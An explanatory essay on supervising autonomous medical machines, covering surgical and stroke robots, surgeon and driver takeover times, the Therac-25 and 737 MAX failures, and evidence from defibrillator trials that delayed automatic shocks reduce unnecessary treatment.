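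Time matters more in stroke treatment than in most surgery. When a clot blocks a large vessel in the brain, a specialist can remove it using a thin tube threaded through the blood vessels, a procedure called thrombectomy. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) estimates that every 10 minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs.

In August 2026 ARPA-H announced awards of up to $175.3 million over five years for robots that could do this and other procedures without direct human input. Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Magnendo and the University of California, San Diego, are each building a robot to navigate the blood vessels. Siemens Healthineers (2026) puts its share at up to $31.1 million. Kitware will receive up to $17.5 million to build a simulator for testing the four robots (Kitware, 2026). Teams at Stanford and Berkeley are working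 on tiny robots that move through the body, one of them to remove clots.

The stated reason is poor access to thrombectomy. ARPA-H's programme page, *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, says that only 12% of the 335,000 eligible patients receive the procedure each year. There are too few trained surgeons, and more than half of Americans live over an hour from an advanced care centre.

A slow robot could still help, and its reaction time, measured in milliseconds, would make little difference. If a specialist needs 40 minutes to remove the clot and a robot takes 41% longer, as SRT-H did in its own task, the extra 16 minutes would add about 64 days of disability at ARPA-H's rate. But if having the robot in a local hospital saved the patient an hour's journey, it would avoid 234 days of disability.

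The shortage of specialists is a stronger argument for autonomy than their distance from patients. A specialist could operate a robot remotely, and work inside blood vessels may tolerate more delay than most telesurgery, but a remote specialist can still treat only one patient at a time. Even an autonomous robot would need a local hospital with a scanner and staff who could deal with a torn vessel.

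ARPA-H doesn't expect results in patients within the programme. After two years, the teams have to show autonomous functions on a bench or in a biological model. After five, they have to demonstrate whole procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

### A saw that corrects itself in the surgeon's hand

The fastest machine in this group is Stryker's handheld Mako saw, which cuts bone for artificial knees without the metal guides that surgeons normally use to line up the blade. In Becker's ASC's *What it took to become the world's first ASC to offer Stryker's robotic saw*, Frank Armocida, a surgeon who helped develop the saw, says it makes around 100 fine adjustments a second as long as the surgeon keeps it within a centimetre of the planned cut. If that figure is right, the saw makes about 30 adjustments before a surgeon could respond once.

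| Machine | Main reason for automating | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | More even stitches | 2.4 times as long as one surgeon, in pigs |
| SRT-H | Consistency now, better use of scans later | Nearly 41% slower than one surgeon |
| Bone-milling robots | Precise fit of the implant | Fast reaction needed only if the bone shifts |
| Water-jet resection | Predictable removal along a map | Quick cutting, but no need for fast reactions |
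| Stroke robots | Too few specialists, too far away | Could save hours of travel and waiting |
| Handheld Mako saw | Accurate cuts without metal guides | About 100 corrections a second |

Only the saw's corrections and the milling robot's automatic stop depend on reacting faster than a person, and neither involves choosing the operation or where to cut. The case for being faster than a surgeon is weakest for the most independent machines, partly because imaging the scene and planning the next move take time. A future robot with faster software might outpace a surgeon, but its designers would still have to show that the operation requires that speed.

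### When a learned policy replaces a fixed rule

STAR has a simple rule for moving tissue. If a marker has moved more than 3 mm, the robot suggests a new plan. A tester can move a marker 2.9 mm, then 3.1 mm, and check that the message changes. If the rule proves too lax, an engineer can lower the threshold to 2 mm and know what else will change.

STAR has a learned part, a neural network that judges whether the tissue has stopped moving. It was right in 90% of a sample of cases from live pigs. The network answers a single yes-or-no question, so the researchers could count its mistakes, and written rules determine what the robot does with the answer. In SRT-H and the rabbit robot, however, the learned policy chooses the movements, and nobody can tell from the policy's millions of numerical settings how close to an artery the robot will go.

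A learned policy is attractive because nobody could write rules for every shape of gallbladder. When STAR missed a stitch, a person had to adjust its position and repeat the stitch. SRT-H recovered from its own errors and needed neither markers nor a special camera. For soft tissue that differs from patient to patient, a learned policy may be the only practical way to automate a long task.

It is hard to know what the policy has learned. Yee and colleagues left out an obvious input, whether the instrument's jaw was open or closed, because with it the policy learned to keep closing a jaw that was already closing. That rule matched the demonstrations but did not depend on the tissue. They also found that the usual check, how closely a policy's actions match recorded ones, was misleading. Among the 31 designs they compared, those that matched the recordings better tended to behave less safely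 in simulation.

It's also hard to predict which changes will make a learned policy fail. Red dye did not stop SRT-H, but a different camera made the rabbit robot's phase recognition fail. Fixed rules fail too, as the skull drill's clutch does in thin bone, but a manufacturer can often work out in advance when they will fail and print this in the instructions.

Most of the evidence for a learned policy has to come from trials, and many are needed. The skull drill plunged in 0.54% of procedures. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less often than that, its makers would need about 550 procedures in a row without a failure. Simulation could supply that many trials if it were realistic enough. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) compares a one-camera version of SRT-H on nine pig tissues with the same policy in a simulator learned from data. The researchers ran each simulated trial three times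 and reported the majority outcome. This is reasonable for checking a simulator, but it can hide the occasional failure that matters most for safety.

Designers can also put fixed rules around a learned policy. In the rabbit operations, the policy could request the electric current that cuts tissue, but the current flowed only if the request passed five checks. The signal had to be strong enough and come twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaw had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and the operator's safety switch had to allow it. Waiting for a second request adds perhaps 0.2 seconds, which is worthwhile when cutting late does no harm and cutting by mistake does. An engineer can test each check separately. None of them can confirm that the jaw has closed on the appendix and not on healthy bowel, so that still depends on the policy and the surgeon watching it.

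## Can a supervising surgeon rescue a machine that fails?

Surgical robots that act by themselves depend on a surgeon to correct their mistakes. Sometimes the surgeon only has to press a stop button. But if stopping would leave the patient in danger, the surgeon has to take over and finish the task by hand, which takes much longer.

A takeover has four steps. The surgeon has to notice the fault, understand it, regain control of the instruments and act correctly. The rescue succeeds only if

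time budget > *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(regain control) + *t*(act)

If a clip slips off an artery, a surgeon who placed it by hand knows which artery it was on, may have seen it close badly, and already has an instrument nearby. A surgeon who was watching a robot place it may notice the blood later, and then has to find the source of the bleeding, take hold of the controls and locate the instruments on the screen before compressing the artery. The rate of bleeding determines how much time there is to do this, regardless of how long the surgeon needs.

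### When stopping is not safe

An eye laser or a bone mill can usually stop at any moment without harming the patient. A robot that clamps, cuts and sews often can't. Surgeons sometimes clamp an artery to operate on an organ without heavy bleeding. If a robot freezes with the clamp closed, the organ gets no blood, but if it opens the clamp, the cut tissue bleeds. Keeping the clamp closed is usually better because it gives the surgeon minutes to take over, though the damage grows with time.

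A half-placed stitch can leave the surgeon much less time. STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, has a 0.5-second needle stroke, and the pause in breathing lasts 1.14 seconds. If the stroke starts when the pause does and the needle jams halfway through, the tissue begins to move again 0.89 seconds after the jam. An arm that holds the needle rigidly could then tear the bowel, while an arm that lets go leaves a sharp needle in moving tissue. Even if the needle does no harm, a half-sewn join leaks, so somebody has to finish it.

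In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made a similar distinction for industrial plants and aircraft. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she argued, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in the air can't shut down, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it first. A surgical robot that is safe to shut down can become unsafe to shut down within a minute, as soon as it closes a clamp or pushes a needle into tissue. Its designer therefore has to decide what the robot should do if it fails at each step. An emergency stop, which industrial standards treat only as a backup, halts the robot's arm but leaves the task unfinished.

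### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person is left with the hardest part of the work and no longer gets practice from the easy parts.

A failure is harder for the supervising surgeon to notice because people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. For example,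 a robot that pulled harder and harder on stuck tissue might look normal until the tissue tore.

Operators take longer to understand the situation when they haven't been making the decisions. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

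Manual skill also fades without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again and have to wait after each action to see its effect. The fault may also require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

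Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster and more accurately than a person, the person can't check in real time that each one is right and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable. She concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

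Bainbridge's paper is a short argument, supported by other people's studies, about operators who watched machines for whole shifts. A surgeon may supervise a robot for only a few minutes at a time and still do other operations by hand, so both attention and skill should decline less. Lack of skill is likely to become a bigger problem later. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned to run them manually, and surgeons who train mainly by watching robots wouldn't have the equivalent experience of operating by hand.

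*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the field's habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the field's usual remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. This is a good reason to keep a surgeon in the room, who may improvise a solution that no designer thought of. But improvising takes time, so Bainbridge's point about fast failures still holds.

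### Attention and over-reliance

A supervising surgeon can fail by looking away, or by looking at the screen and assuming the machine must be right. These failures need different remedies, because an alarm can bring back the surgeon's attention but can't make the surgeon doubt the machine.

Most evidence from operating rooms concerns robots that the surgeon steers. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons tend to immerse themselves in the console and block out the rest of the room. They can't see the patient, the team or the robot's arms clearly, and the arms often collide. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* reports a survey of 152 surgeons and trainees in 35 countries. Of these, 32% agreed that robotic surgery had made them or their colleagues less aware of what was happening during an operation than ordinary keyhole surgery did. Respondents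 with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. The survey measured opinions, and surgeons who have lost awareness may not know it.

Experience can also make a supervisor wait longer. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four recorded runs, the robot eventually got stuck, and the participant could step in once to direct it to a new place. People who knew more about robots gave it more time to recover before stepping in than novices did.

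Waiting does little harm when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but it could be disastrous when a robot is cutting near an artery. The experiment doesn't show whether experienced surgeons would wait in the second case. Only five participants counted as experienced. The statistical analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

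Telling supervisors how confident the robot is may not help either. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Conlon and others in which novices ignored a robot's reports of its own confidence.

In the interviews for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants wanted the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the operating. They expected the surgeon to intervene if necessary, and their concerns included over-reliance on the robot.

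### How long drivers take to resume control

Most measurements of takeover come from cars that drive themselves but sometimes signal the driver to take back control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They define takeover time as the time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

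*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* separates the driver's reaction from the time it takes to regain control. In 540 takeovers, drivers pressed a button to take over and then had to bring the car under control.

| Measurement | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 520 published cases, reported by Liang and colleagues | 2.72 s | Study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
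| 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, reported by Liang and colleagues | 1.14 s | Manufacturers' averages from 0.83 to 3.10 s |
| 540 takeovers, time to react | 3.12 s | 1.95 to 5.55 s, standard deviation 0.62 s |
| The same 540 takeovers, additional time to regain control | 3.89 s | 0.05 to 21.20 s, standard deviation 2.81 s |

Adding the last two rows gives an average of about 7 seconds. Drivers differed much more in how long they took to regain control than in how quickly they reacted. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times to regain control in the last row follow a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, about one takeover in 20 takes more than 9 seconds after the button press.

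A driver who takes over from a self-driving car can be slow to regain control because the car may not respond as it did before. Stanford University's Bio-X institute describes an experiment in which people drove a short course, let the car drive itself back, and then drove again after the researchers had changed the steering. The drivers had trouble adjusting; for example, they steered too little. A surgeon who takes over from a robot may likewise find that the tissue is under more tension than it appears to be, or that the instruments are at an awkward angle.

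People can also need much longer to take control when nothing is urgent. Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people took control of a simulated car at 70 miles per hour without any emergency, and were slower when they had a distracting task. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) cites times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers of this kind.

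These figures may be too high for a surgeon, because many of the drivers were busy with something else, while a supervising surgeon should be watching the operation. They may also be too low, because timing started when the car sounded an alarm. If a surgical robot fails without an alarm, the surgeon also needs time to notice the failure.

When a tool is 2 mm from a blood vessel and moving toward it at 1 mm/s, the surgeon has 2 seconds to act. That is enough time to press a stop button, but it is less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

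### Few experiments with surgical robots

Researchers have published very little about surgeons taking over from robots, and no published experiment seems to have timed them doing so when an autonomous robot was failing during an operation. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robots that assist surgeons, mostly lists results such as lower workload, shorter task times and greater user confidence, which show how well the robots work when nothing goes wrong.

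In the closest experiment, Levendovics and colleagues fitted a steering wheel to the console of a da Vinci surgical robot and connected it to a driving simulator. Fifteen drivers sat with their heads outside the console, typing a text message, while the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the driver had to take over. Half of the alarms were false because the pedestrian was safely on the pavement.

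Drivers took an average of 2.82 seconds to take over in the runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in the others. That left them only 0.2 or 0.3 seconds to avoid the pedestrian, although most collisions were with the kerb. Takeover time had no clear relationship with collisions. But in the last two of the four runs, drivers who could answer more questions about the scene had fewer collisions. Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than reacting quickly.

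This is plausible but not well established. Across the four runs combined, the link between awareness and collisions was weak and could have been due to chance. The evidence also comes from driving rather than surgery, and the drivers answered the questions after each run, so a crash may have affected what they remembered.

### Supervising from a distance

Transmission delay means that a remote supervisor sees the fault late and that the command to stop takes longer to reach the machine. With a total delay of 200 ms, the usual upper limit for telesurgery, a simple reaction of 0.23 seconds becomes 0.43 seconds. The same delay lengthens an average takeover of 2.72 seconds by only 7%. Delay therefore matters much more when the surgeon only has to press stop than when the surgeon has to work out what has happened.

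After the surgeon takes over, the delay affects every movement. The surgeon sees the effect of each correction late and may overshoot, like the inexperienced operators Bainbridge describes. Making small movements and waiting for the image to update after each one avoids this but slows the rescue.

If the connection fails, the remote surgeon can do nothing. The robot has to hold a reasonably safe position by itself until someone beside the patient takes over. That person may need to open the abdomen to stop a bleed, which the remote surgeon couldn't do by hand even with a perfect connection. According to the American College of Surgeons, it is still an open question how a remote surgeon should manage complications during an operation.

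### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses to patients, some of whom died.

To make X-rays, the machine used a much stronger electron beam, which had to hit a metal target before it reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that kept the beam off if the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, where errors could let the strong beam reach the patient directly. According to an abstract of Leveson and Turner's article, the main causes were these errors and the manufacturer's poor software engineering, although operators sometimes made mistakes too.

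In March 1986 a 33-year-old man received a radiation overdose at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator was outside the shielded treatment room, as usual. According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *How to Kill People with Bad Software*, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator couldn't see or hear the patient. The overdose took less than a second, so even a working monitor would have shown the patient's reaction only after the harm was done.

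A monitor might have prevented a second overdose. According to BTW Media, the Therac-25's console could show little or no dose after a massive one and let the operator continue. In Tyler the operator continued, and the beam struck the patient again. The operator had time to stop before the second dose but had wrong information.

In December 1985, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, treated a woman with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Her skin then turned red in a striped pattern, but staff kept treating her with the machine. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until they understood later accidents. Staff found further evidence of an overdose only in February 1987, more than a year after the 1985 treatment.

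The interlocks would have protected patients even if no one noticed the fault. They only had to keep the beam off whenever its parts were in the wrong place, which is much easier than finding every error in the software. But hardware backups are not always independent now. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, that software often controls the ones that remain. A software error could then disable both the machine and its backup.

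### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down to help prevent a stall. A Lion Air flight crashed after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. In both accidents, MCAS acted on false information about the angle of the nose and repeatedly forced the aircraft down.

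The pilots could override MCAS, and the safety assessment assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* examined this assumption. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots did not respond as assumed. False readings had set off several alarms and warnings at once, and the pilots had to work out which procedure came first.

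According to the radio station KALW (2019), neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests examined how the combined alarms would affect pilots. The alarms could increase the pilots' workload and didn't prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately, according to the magazine Aerospace America. Bainbridge had warned 36 years earlier that many flashing lights would confuse operators.

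The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It asked for tests that include every alarm a fault could trigger. An equivalent test for a surgical robot would give surgeons an unexpected fault, with all its alarms, and measure how long they took to make the patient safe. If surgeons know the robot is about to fail, the test mainly measures their reaction time.

### Can designers give the surgeon more time?

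Defenders of human supervision accept that people react slowly but argue that designers can plan for it. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) describes supervised autonomy as perhaps the most promising arrangement, because robots move precisely and surgeons can oversee them and intervene. Training, earlier alerts, a gradual handover and slower robot movement could give the surgeon a better chance of intervening in time.

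The best evidence for alerts comes from *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe et al., 2025). A da Vinci research robot had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a given shape. Its software averaged the movements computed by five neural networks, which had been trained on the same data from different random starting points. If the spread of the networks' outputs didn't fall enough after the first movement, the robot signaled a person to take over and finish the task by remote control.

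Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials, or 52.5%. With alerts based on disagreement about position, the failure rate fell to 5%, and in all the remaining failures the robot issued no alert. The alerts came early, but the researchers didn't measure how long the person took to respond, and removing dead tissue is a task that can be delayed.

The robot also asked for help in 4 of the 19 trials that it would have completed alone. The trials included many difficult cases. If a robot failed in only 1% of tasks but had the same error rates when asking for help, it would make about 23 unnecessary requests for every necessary one, and surgeons might start to ignore its requests. Combining two measures of disagreement caught one more failure but raised the number of unnecessary requests from 4 to 9.

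Driving experiments suggest how early an alert should come. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. In another, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. Liang and colleagues conclude that extra time helps only up to a point, partly because drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm.

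Real machines can give far less warning than this. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars on the road prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

Touch can help people notice a fault. In *Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation*, people who operated a remote robot detected failures better when they could feel its guidance as well as see it, but they also found the work more tiring. None of the participants was an expert.

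In a gradual handover, the machine slows down or holds its position while the person takes over one part of the task at a time. Self-driving cars can already brake before the driver takes over. Thompson and colleagues tried a related arrangement, in which a person always controlled one robot arm and took over the other when the software prompted them. This should help the surgeon stay familiar with the task. All 10 trials succeeded, but only one needed the takeover, so they provide little evidence of how well the arrangement works.

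Slower movement also gives the surgeon more time, but the robot may have to slow down a lot. At the rabbit robot's speed limit of 50 mm/s, an instrument covers 2 mm in 0.04 seconds. It would have to move nearly 70 times more slowly to give a surgeon the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds over the same distance. A designer could impose that speed near delicate structures only, but slowing the robot wouldn't help with a bleeding artery.

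Training improves what people do after they take over more clearly than it speeds up the takeover. Levendovics's drivers took about as long to take over in the last run as in the first, but they understood the scene better and had fewer collisions. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) tested a checklist with 31 surgeons and trainees in simulated breakdowns of a da Vinci robot. The checklist covers the robot's most frequent malfunctions, but a supervisor also has to deal with rare ones.

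Bainbridge thought that well-practised responses could give operators more time when a failure isn't too fast. She recommended regular manual work or realistic simulators, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Supervisors of the most reliable machines may need the most training, because their normal work gives them almost no practice at handling failures.

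## When does acting quickly do more harm than waiting?

When a hazard develops too fast for a person to respond, only an automatic device can help, but its response can also hurt the patient. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device under the skin that shocks the heart when it detects a rhythm that could kill. From the 1980s until the 2000s, doctors generally set ICDs to react as quickly as possible. A large 2012 trial found that patients did better when the device waited longer or ignored slower rhythms.

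### How a defibrillator decides to shock

The most dangerous rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, quiver and stop pumping blood. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heartbeat that starts in the ventricles. It can turn into fibrillation, but it can also stop by itself, and some patients barely notice it.

An ICD measures the time between heartbeats. At a rate of *R* beats per minute (bpm), that interval is

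interval = 60,000 ms / *R*

so 200 bpm corresponds to 300 ms. The doctor sets a threshold rate and the number of short intervals that the device must count before it treats the patient. A common rule requires 30 of the last 40 intervals to be short, which allows for a few missed beats. At 200 bpm, 30 intervals take 9 seconds. An older rule of 12 out of 16 takes as little as 3.6 seconds.

Heart rate alone can mislead, because exercise or a disturbance in the heart's upper chambers can also make the ventricles beat fast. Many ICDs therefore run further checks. If the ventricles are beating faster than the upper chambers, as they do in more than 80% of ventricular tachycardias, the problem almost certainly started in the ventricles. A device can also check whether the beats are regular and compare the shape of their electrical signal with that of a stored normal beat.

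An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) often starts with pacing, a short burst of weak pulses that can interrupt a tachycardia and usually doesn't hurt. Before it can deliver a shock, it has to charge a capacitor, which takes several more seconds.

### Why nobody approves the shock

Fibrillation makes the patient unconscious within seconds, so the patient can't approve the shock. A doctor could approve it only by watching the patient's heart signal day and night. Without a working ICD, the patient depends on whoever is nearby. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes two patients whose ICDs didn't shock them. Paramedics shocked them about 9 and 13 minutes after the patients collapsed, and both patients died.

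*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes asking patients to confirm treatment through a phone app. This might work for a tachycardia that leaves the patient awake. But the device would still have to act by itself if the patient didn't answer, because they might be asleep or unconscious.

The doctor sets the threshold and delay of an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) beforehand in the clinic, and neither the doctor nor the patient decides when it delivers a shock. Yet an ICD that counts heartbeats for 9 seconds takes about 40 times as long as a person needs to press a button at an expected flash. A cardiologist who happened to be watching the signal could respond sooner. The ICD has to be automatic because no cardiologist is there to watch, and that doesn't settle how fast it should be.

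### The MADIT-RIT trial

The Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial – Reduce Inappropriate Therapy (MADIT-RIT) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming an ICD. All were at high risk of a life-threatening ventricular arrhythmia but had not yet had one. The researchers followed them for 1.4 years on average. The main outcome was the first inappropriate therapy, meaning pacing or a shock for something other than a sustained ventricular arrhythmia.

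The table shows how long the device waited at each heart rate after detecting a fast rhythm. A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in two groups, so 0.21 means the event happened at about a fifth of the rate in the conventional group.

| Group | 170–199 bpm | 200–249 bpm | 250 bpm or more | Hazard ratio, inappropriate therapy | Hazard ratio, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
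| High-rate (500 patients) | No treatment | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Delayed (486 patients) | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s | 0.24 | 0.56 |

In the conventional group, 20% of patients received inappropriate therapy, compared with 4% in the high-rate group. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* also highlights the lower death rate in the high-rate group, where about 16 patients died (3.2%), compared with 34 in the conventional group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio for death is 0.24 to 0.85, so the true benefit could be much smaller than a halving of deaths. For the delayed group, the interval is 0.30 to 1.02, which just includes no benefit.

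### Why waiting helped

Many fast rhythms end before they do any harm. *State of the art of ICD programming* cites an earlier trial in which 34% of fast ventricular tachycardias stopped while the device was charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. A 60-second delay gives a slower tachycardia far more time to stop. The higher threshold excludes many of the fast rhythms that come from exercise or the upper chambers, but not all, since some exceed 200 bpm.

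The share of patients who received appropriate therapy, meaning treatment for a real ventricular arrhythmia, also fell from 22% in the conventional group to 9% in the high-rate group. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many slower tachycardias end by themselves, since patients came to no extra harm. An ICD can therefore identify a rhythm correctly and treat a patient who didn't need it. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* makes the same point about successful shocks, which show that the device can stop a fast rhythm, though the patient might have survived without the shock.

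Shocks can also do harm, because they are painful, cause anxiety and can trigger dangerous rhythms. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients in which shocks for ventricular arrhythmias were associated with a 20% higher risk of death. This doesn't prove that the shocks raised the risk, because patients with sicker hearts need more of them.

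The lower death rate in MADIT-RIT's high-rate group is harder to explain. Inappropriate shocks affected about 4% of the conventional group and 2% of the high-rate group, a difference of roughly 10 people, but the conventional group had about 18 more deaths. Even if all the extra shocks had been fatal, they couldn't account for all the extra deaths. Most of the inappropriate therapy was pacing, and the American College of Cardiology suggests that pacing may be harmful too, but the pooled analysis found no similar link between pacing and death.

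Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues describe the cause of the lower mortality as "incompletely evaluated" in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*. Few patients died, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The drop in inappropriate therapy is much more certain. Waiting didn't increase deaths, which is enough to weaken the case for the old practice of treating quickly.

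### Later trials and current settings

Waiting also led to better results in two later randomised trials. ADVANCE III, with 1,902 patients, compared devices that required 30 out of 40 heartbeat intervals to be fast before treating with devices that required 18 out of 24. The longer count led to fewer treatments, inappropriate shocks and hospital admissions, without more fainting. Deaths didn't differ significantly, perhaps because the comparison group's devices already waited longer than those in MADIT-RIT's conventional group. PROVIDE, with 1,670 patients, combined longer counts with higher heart-rate thresholds. This reduced the rate of shocks over two years by 36% and the risk of death by about 30% (confidence interval 2% to 50%).

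One meta-analysis of six studies found 30% fewer deaths with programming that reduced treatment. Because it included MADIT-RIT, it doesn't independently confirm that trial's result. The trials also tested different combinations of delay, threshold and rhythm checks, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

Based on these results, a 2015 international consensus statement recommended that the ICD wait to treat a fast rhythm until it has lasted 6 to 12 seconds or 30 intervals. For patients who haven't had a dangerous arrhythmia, the lowest rate that triggers treatment should be between 185 and 200 bpm. For those who have, it should be at least 10 bpm below the rate of their known tachycardia, and no higher than 200 bpm. Above 250 bpm, the statement had only indirect evidence for a delay longer than 2.5 seconds, from findings that counting 30 intervals is safe at that rate.

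*Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) says that Western doctors have widely adopted this approach, but that its value is less clear in Asian patients, who more often receive an ICD after a dangerous arrhythmia and more often have other kinds of heart disease.

Some doctors have gone further and set ICDs to treat only rhythms above 220 bpm. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients with this setting. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. But the registry has no randomised comparison group, so it can't show that a 220 bpm threshold is better than a 200 bpm one.

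### When the defibrillator waits too long

Thøgersen and colleagues collected 10 cases in which a normally functioning ICD failed to treat fibrillation in time. Five patients died as a result, four needed an external shock, and the ICD rescued one after a delay. In nine cases, the fibrillation didn't meet the programmed criteria. Seven of those nine ICDs had thresholds that followed the consensus statement, but no published trial had tested those thresholds on the same manufacturer's devices.

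Fibrillation produces weak, uneven signals, and an ICD can miss some of them. It then measures a heart rate lower than the true one, and the higher its threshold, the more likely the measured rate is to fall below it. In the patient whom paramedics reached after 13 minutes, the ICD detected fibrillation and started charging, but then missed so many signals that it classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock. Its threshold was 190 bpm. Thøgersen and colleagues conclude that it would have delivered the shock with a threshold of 180 bpm, the setting that a trial had tested for that manufacturer. In another patient's ICD, one part of the detection rule required consecutive short intervals between beats, so each missed beat reset the count to zero.

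Ten cases can't show how often this happens. Monkhouse argues in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* that it is more common than doctors think, because hospitals rarely retrieve the data from a patient's ICD after death. US reports of untreated arrhythmias rose faster than the number of new implants from 2019 to 2023. At Barts Heart Centre in London, a review of 849 patients with similar settings found no missed arrhythmias over about 20 months. Staff later learned from data downloaded by chance that six patients had died without the shocks they needed.

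These findings are compatible. With no cases among 849 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 280, or 14 cases among the clinic's roughly 4,000 ICD patients.

In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) revised the settings for each manufacturer after reports like these. But they note that case reports overrepresent failures to treat, because doctors record these in detail, while patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never know it. They therefore give more weight to randomised trials and large registries than to individual cases.

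That approach is better for settings that a trial has tested. A trial that counts all deaths includes patients who died because the ICD waited, even if nobody checked the device's data afterwards. It can still miss a rare fault, and it provides little evidence about another manufacturer's ICD that counts beats differently.

### How sure must the machine be?

The same choice arises for any protective function. Let *p* be the probability that a detected hazard is real, *D* the extra harm from delay if it is, and *F* the harm from a false activation. Acting immediately is better when

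*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Expanding the right side gives *p* × *D* > *F* − *p* × *F*. Adding *p* × *F* to both sides and dividing by *D* + *F* gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*D* + *F*)

How likely a hazard must be before the machine should act depends only on the ratio between the harm of acting on a false alarm and the harm of waiting when the hazard is real. If the two harms are equal, the machine should act when the hazard is more likely real than not.

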